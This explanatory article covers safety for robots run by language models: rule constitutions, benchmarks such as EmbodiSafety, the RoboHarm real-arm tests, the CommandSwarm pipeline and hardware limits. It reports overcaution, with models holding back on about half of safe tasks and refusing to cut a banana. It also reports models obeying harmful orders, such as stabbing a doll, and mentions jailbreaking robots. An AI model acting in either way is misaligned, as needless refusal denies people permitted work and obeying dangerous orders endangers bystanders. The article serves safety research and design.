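A general rule covers situations that its author never thought of, but it relies on the model to work out what the rule requires. "Do no harm" scored 86.3% on the ASIMOV test with a normal prompt, higher than Asimov's laws. Sermanet and colleagues point out that this score may reflect the model more than the rule, since three words give little guidance. When the prompt swaps the meanings of good and bad, a general rule contains few specifics that could still guide the model.

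A specific rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" still works with a badly behaved model, because applying it doesn't require an idea of what is good. But specific rules can be absurd outside the situation that inspired them. One generated rule told robots not to touch door handles without adult supervision. In a live demonstration, a model with a generated constitution objected to cutting a banana because the banana was fragile.

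Long lists are also hard to check. The best constitution in the table is about 298,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel. Few hospital managers would read it before approving it, and including it in every prompt slows the model down. The 32 rules from science fiction total only about 12,500 characters and scored two points lower on average.

Amending a rule can make it worse. Ten rounds of amendment lowered the average score of Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. Perhaps "minimise harm" left more room for interpretation than "may not injure", though the researchers don't establish the cause. Other lists of rules improved, including one that rose from 68.7% to 80.6% after five rounds.

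A sensible constitution would probably combine a few general principles with specific rules for the building where the robot works. A factory might want every robot to freeze when a person comes near, but a hospital robot that did this would be useless.

### From answering questions to acting safely

A model that correctly answers "Should a robot put a screwdriver in a toaster?" may still plan to do it when the order is worded differently. The test question mentions the danger, but a working robot has to notice it among everything else in the camera image, choose a safe action and carry it out in time.

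Later versions of the ASIMOV test measure some of these abilities. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested leading models from three companies. On average, the models recognised the likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time, but the best model scored only 74% when asked how a proposed action would affect the risk. Models generally did worse on videos than on text.

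The models did badly at applying stated limits to what they could see. In one example, the prompt gave the robot a lifting limit of 20 kilograms, and the user asked the model to point to objects in a picture that met the robot's limits. The model could only estimate how much each object weighed. Across limits of this kind, the models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

Those were 2025 models. The newest broad test, by Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It gives a model an order and one or more computer-generated pictures. The model must choose whether to go ahead, refuse, ask a question or add precautions, and in longer tasks it may also have to recover from a mistake or call a person. It then has to identify the danger and propose a suitable next action. On the 1,092 tasks with a single picture, the scores fell at each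 stage:

| Model | Right kind of response | Danger also identified | Action also suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.6% | 69.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.6% | 67.7% | 55.8% |

On tasks with a sequence of pictures, the final scores were 61.5% and 57.2%. The models rarely went ahead when they shouldn't have. Opus 5.5 did so in only 4.6% of the single-picture tasks that called for refusal, a question or precautions. But it also held back in 49.2% of the tasks that were safe to do straight away. In a fleet, holding back that often could cause a backlog of requests like Waymo's.

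Training on examples can make this worse. Cui and colleagues trained two small models on 40,000 examples. The models' overall scores rose, but they more often called for human help with mistakes the robot could have fixed itself.

EmbodiSafety still tests answers about pictures. RoboHarm, a 2026 experiment, gave dangerous orders to real robot arms. According to Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing*, it used five tasks, with 20 attempts at each:

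- Claude Fable 5.1 refused 20 of its 100 orders on safety grounds and completed 34. All the refusals were for stabbing a baby doll. It put a can of compressed air on a heater in 16 of 20 attempts.
- GPT-6 Astra made two safety refusals and completed 60 orders, including 17 stabbings of the doll.
- MolmoAct2, which turns pictures and orders directly into movement and can't refuse in words, completed six.

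Clumsiness often prevented the harm. ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku* reports that Fable 5.1 put the screwdriver in the toaster in six of 20 attempts and Astra in seven, and that both tried and failed in the rest. This protection will disappear as robots become more skilful. The experiment used only one wording for each order and compared models rather than constitutions, so it doesn't show how much a written rule would have helped.

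In July, Google DeepMind (2026) added ASIMOV-Agentic to its existing tests. It measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands to the robot's movement software and asks for help when unsure. People have talked robots run by language models out of their rules, and in November the company released ASIMOV-Jailbreak to measure resistance to this. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of disguised unsafe requests, up from 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026). These are the company's own figures, and nobody outside it has verified them.

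### CommandSwarm

The tests above all involve one robot. Majeed and Majid (2026), in *CommandSwarm*, used a language model to command a group, but gave it much less freedom than AutoRT did. Their system turns a spoken or typed command into a plan for a swarm:

1. A translation model puts the command into English.
2. A safety filter, which is another model, rejects commands that are dangerous or outside the swarm's job.
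3. A language model writes a behaviour tree, a plan that arranges actions in order and specifies what to do if one fails. Its prompt lists the actions and conditions that it may use.
4. An ordinary program checks the plan's format and compares every action and condition with the approved list. If anything is wrong, nothing runs.

The commands were simple, such as finding a target, approaching it and turning red. Majeed and Majid compared eleven fairly small models and gave one of the best extra training on 2,063 artificial examples. They then tested it on 50 new commands, with up to two worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the share of plans that passed the final check:

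| Worked examples in the prompt | Before extra training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% |
| One | 86% | 92% |
| Two | 94% | 98% |

The final check makes these failures fairly harmless, because the robots stay where they are when a plan is rejected. But it only confirms that the plan has the right form and uses approved actions. For example, one of the test commands was to form a line, and a plan to line robots up across a fire exit would pass. To catch that, the check would also need a map and a rule about exits.

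Majeed and Majid ran everything in a simulator and didn't test the safety filter separately. They consider the system suitable for research and controlled settings, and recommend that any real deployment add human approval for sensitive tasks, limits on where robots may go, and an emergency stop.

The emergency stop can't go through the language models because they are too slow. Translating a spoken command took about 4 seconds on average, and the safety filter and planning took further time. A robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel about 4 metres before the system had translated a command to stop.

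### When every robot has the same model

A shared constitution makes a fleet easy to correct. If a robot in one hospital serves tea to a child, someone can add a rule against it that evening, and every robot in the fleet can have the rule the next morning. Sermanet and colleagues argue that a shared constitution could also align robots that run different models, much as shared laws do for people.

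A mistake spreads just as fast. If the rule about door handles got into an update, every robot in the hospital might stop at the first closed door. The same would happen if the text were correct but the model misread it. Copies of a model can still give different answers because each robot's camera shows something different, so a fleet can't rely on them to make the same choice.

Having a model check itself provides less protection than it seems to. In AutoRT's test with dangerous scenes, the filter with the constitution caught 35 of 41 unsuitable tasks when the proposing model had no rules, but only 10 of 15 when the proposing model had the same constitution. The numbers are small, but the reason may be that the tasks that got past the rules the first time were the ones that the rules, or the model's reading of them, handled badly, so a second reading tended to miss them too. A judge built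 on a different model might catch more.

Robots from different makers may share a model without their owners realising it. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google DeepMind model card, 2026). A weakness in the underlying model could therefore affect every robot system built on it, whatever each company writes in its constitution.

The same rules can also work differently when the model changes. On the injury questions, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. With only 163 human-labelled answers, each difference amounts to two to four answers and could be chance. Still, a fleet's owner should repeat the safety tests whenever the model changes, even if the rules stay the same.

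An owner could also try each update on a few robots before sending it to the rest. Sermanet and colleagues suggest detecting tampering by regularly comparing a short code calculated from each robot's constitution with the code for the official version.

### Keeping physical limits outside the model

Limits on speed, distance and force belong in separate controllers that the language model can't override. In the tests by Jindal and colleagues, even the best model broke stated physical limits more than a third of the time. A controller can measure the force on a robot's joints without interpreting a sentence or guessing an object's weight from a picture.

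A controller is also faster than a language model. Jindal and colleagues asked models to watch videos of accidents and identify the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second covers 75 centimetres in that time.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends connecting the model that moves the robot both to a reasoning model, which can recognise dangerous situations, and to low-level controllers that prevent collisions and regulate force. Ahn and colleagues took similar precautions with their AutoRT robots, which paused if the force on a joint passed a set limit. Each robot had a physical stop button, and a person kept all the robots in sight unless the work area was fenced off.

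Physical limits can prevent harm that isn't apparent from the wording of an order. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, warns that a harmless-sounding instruction can overload a robot arm's joints. But limits on movement wouldn't stop a robot from mixing bleach with ammonia, one of the RoboHarm tasks, because it can pour slowly and with very little force while nobody is within reach of its arm. The mixture produces a poisonous gas. To prevent this, either the model has to recognise the danger or a person has to keep the bottles away from the robot. The AutoRT team wrote rules against handling dangerous objects and also removed such objects from the rooms.
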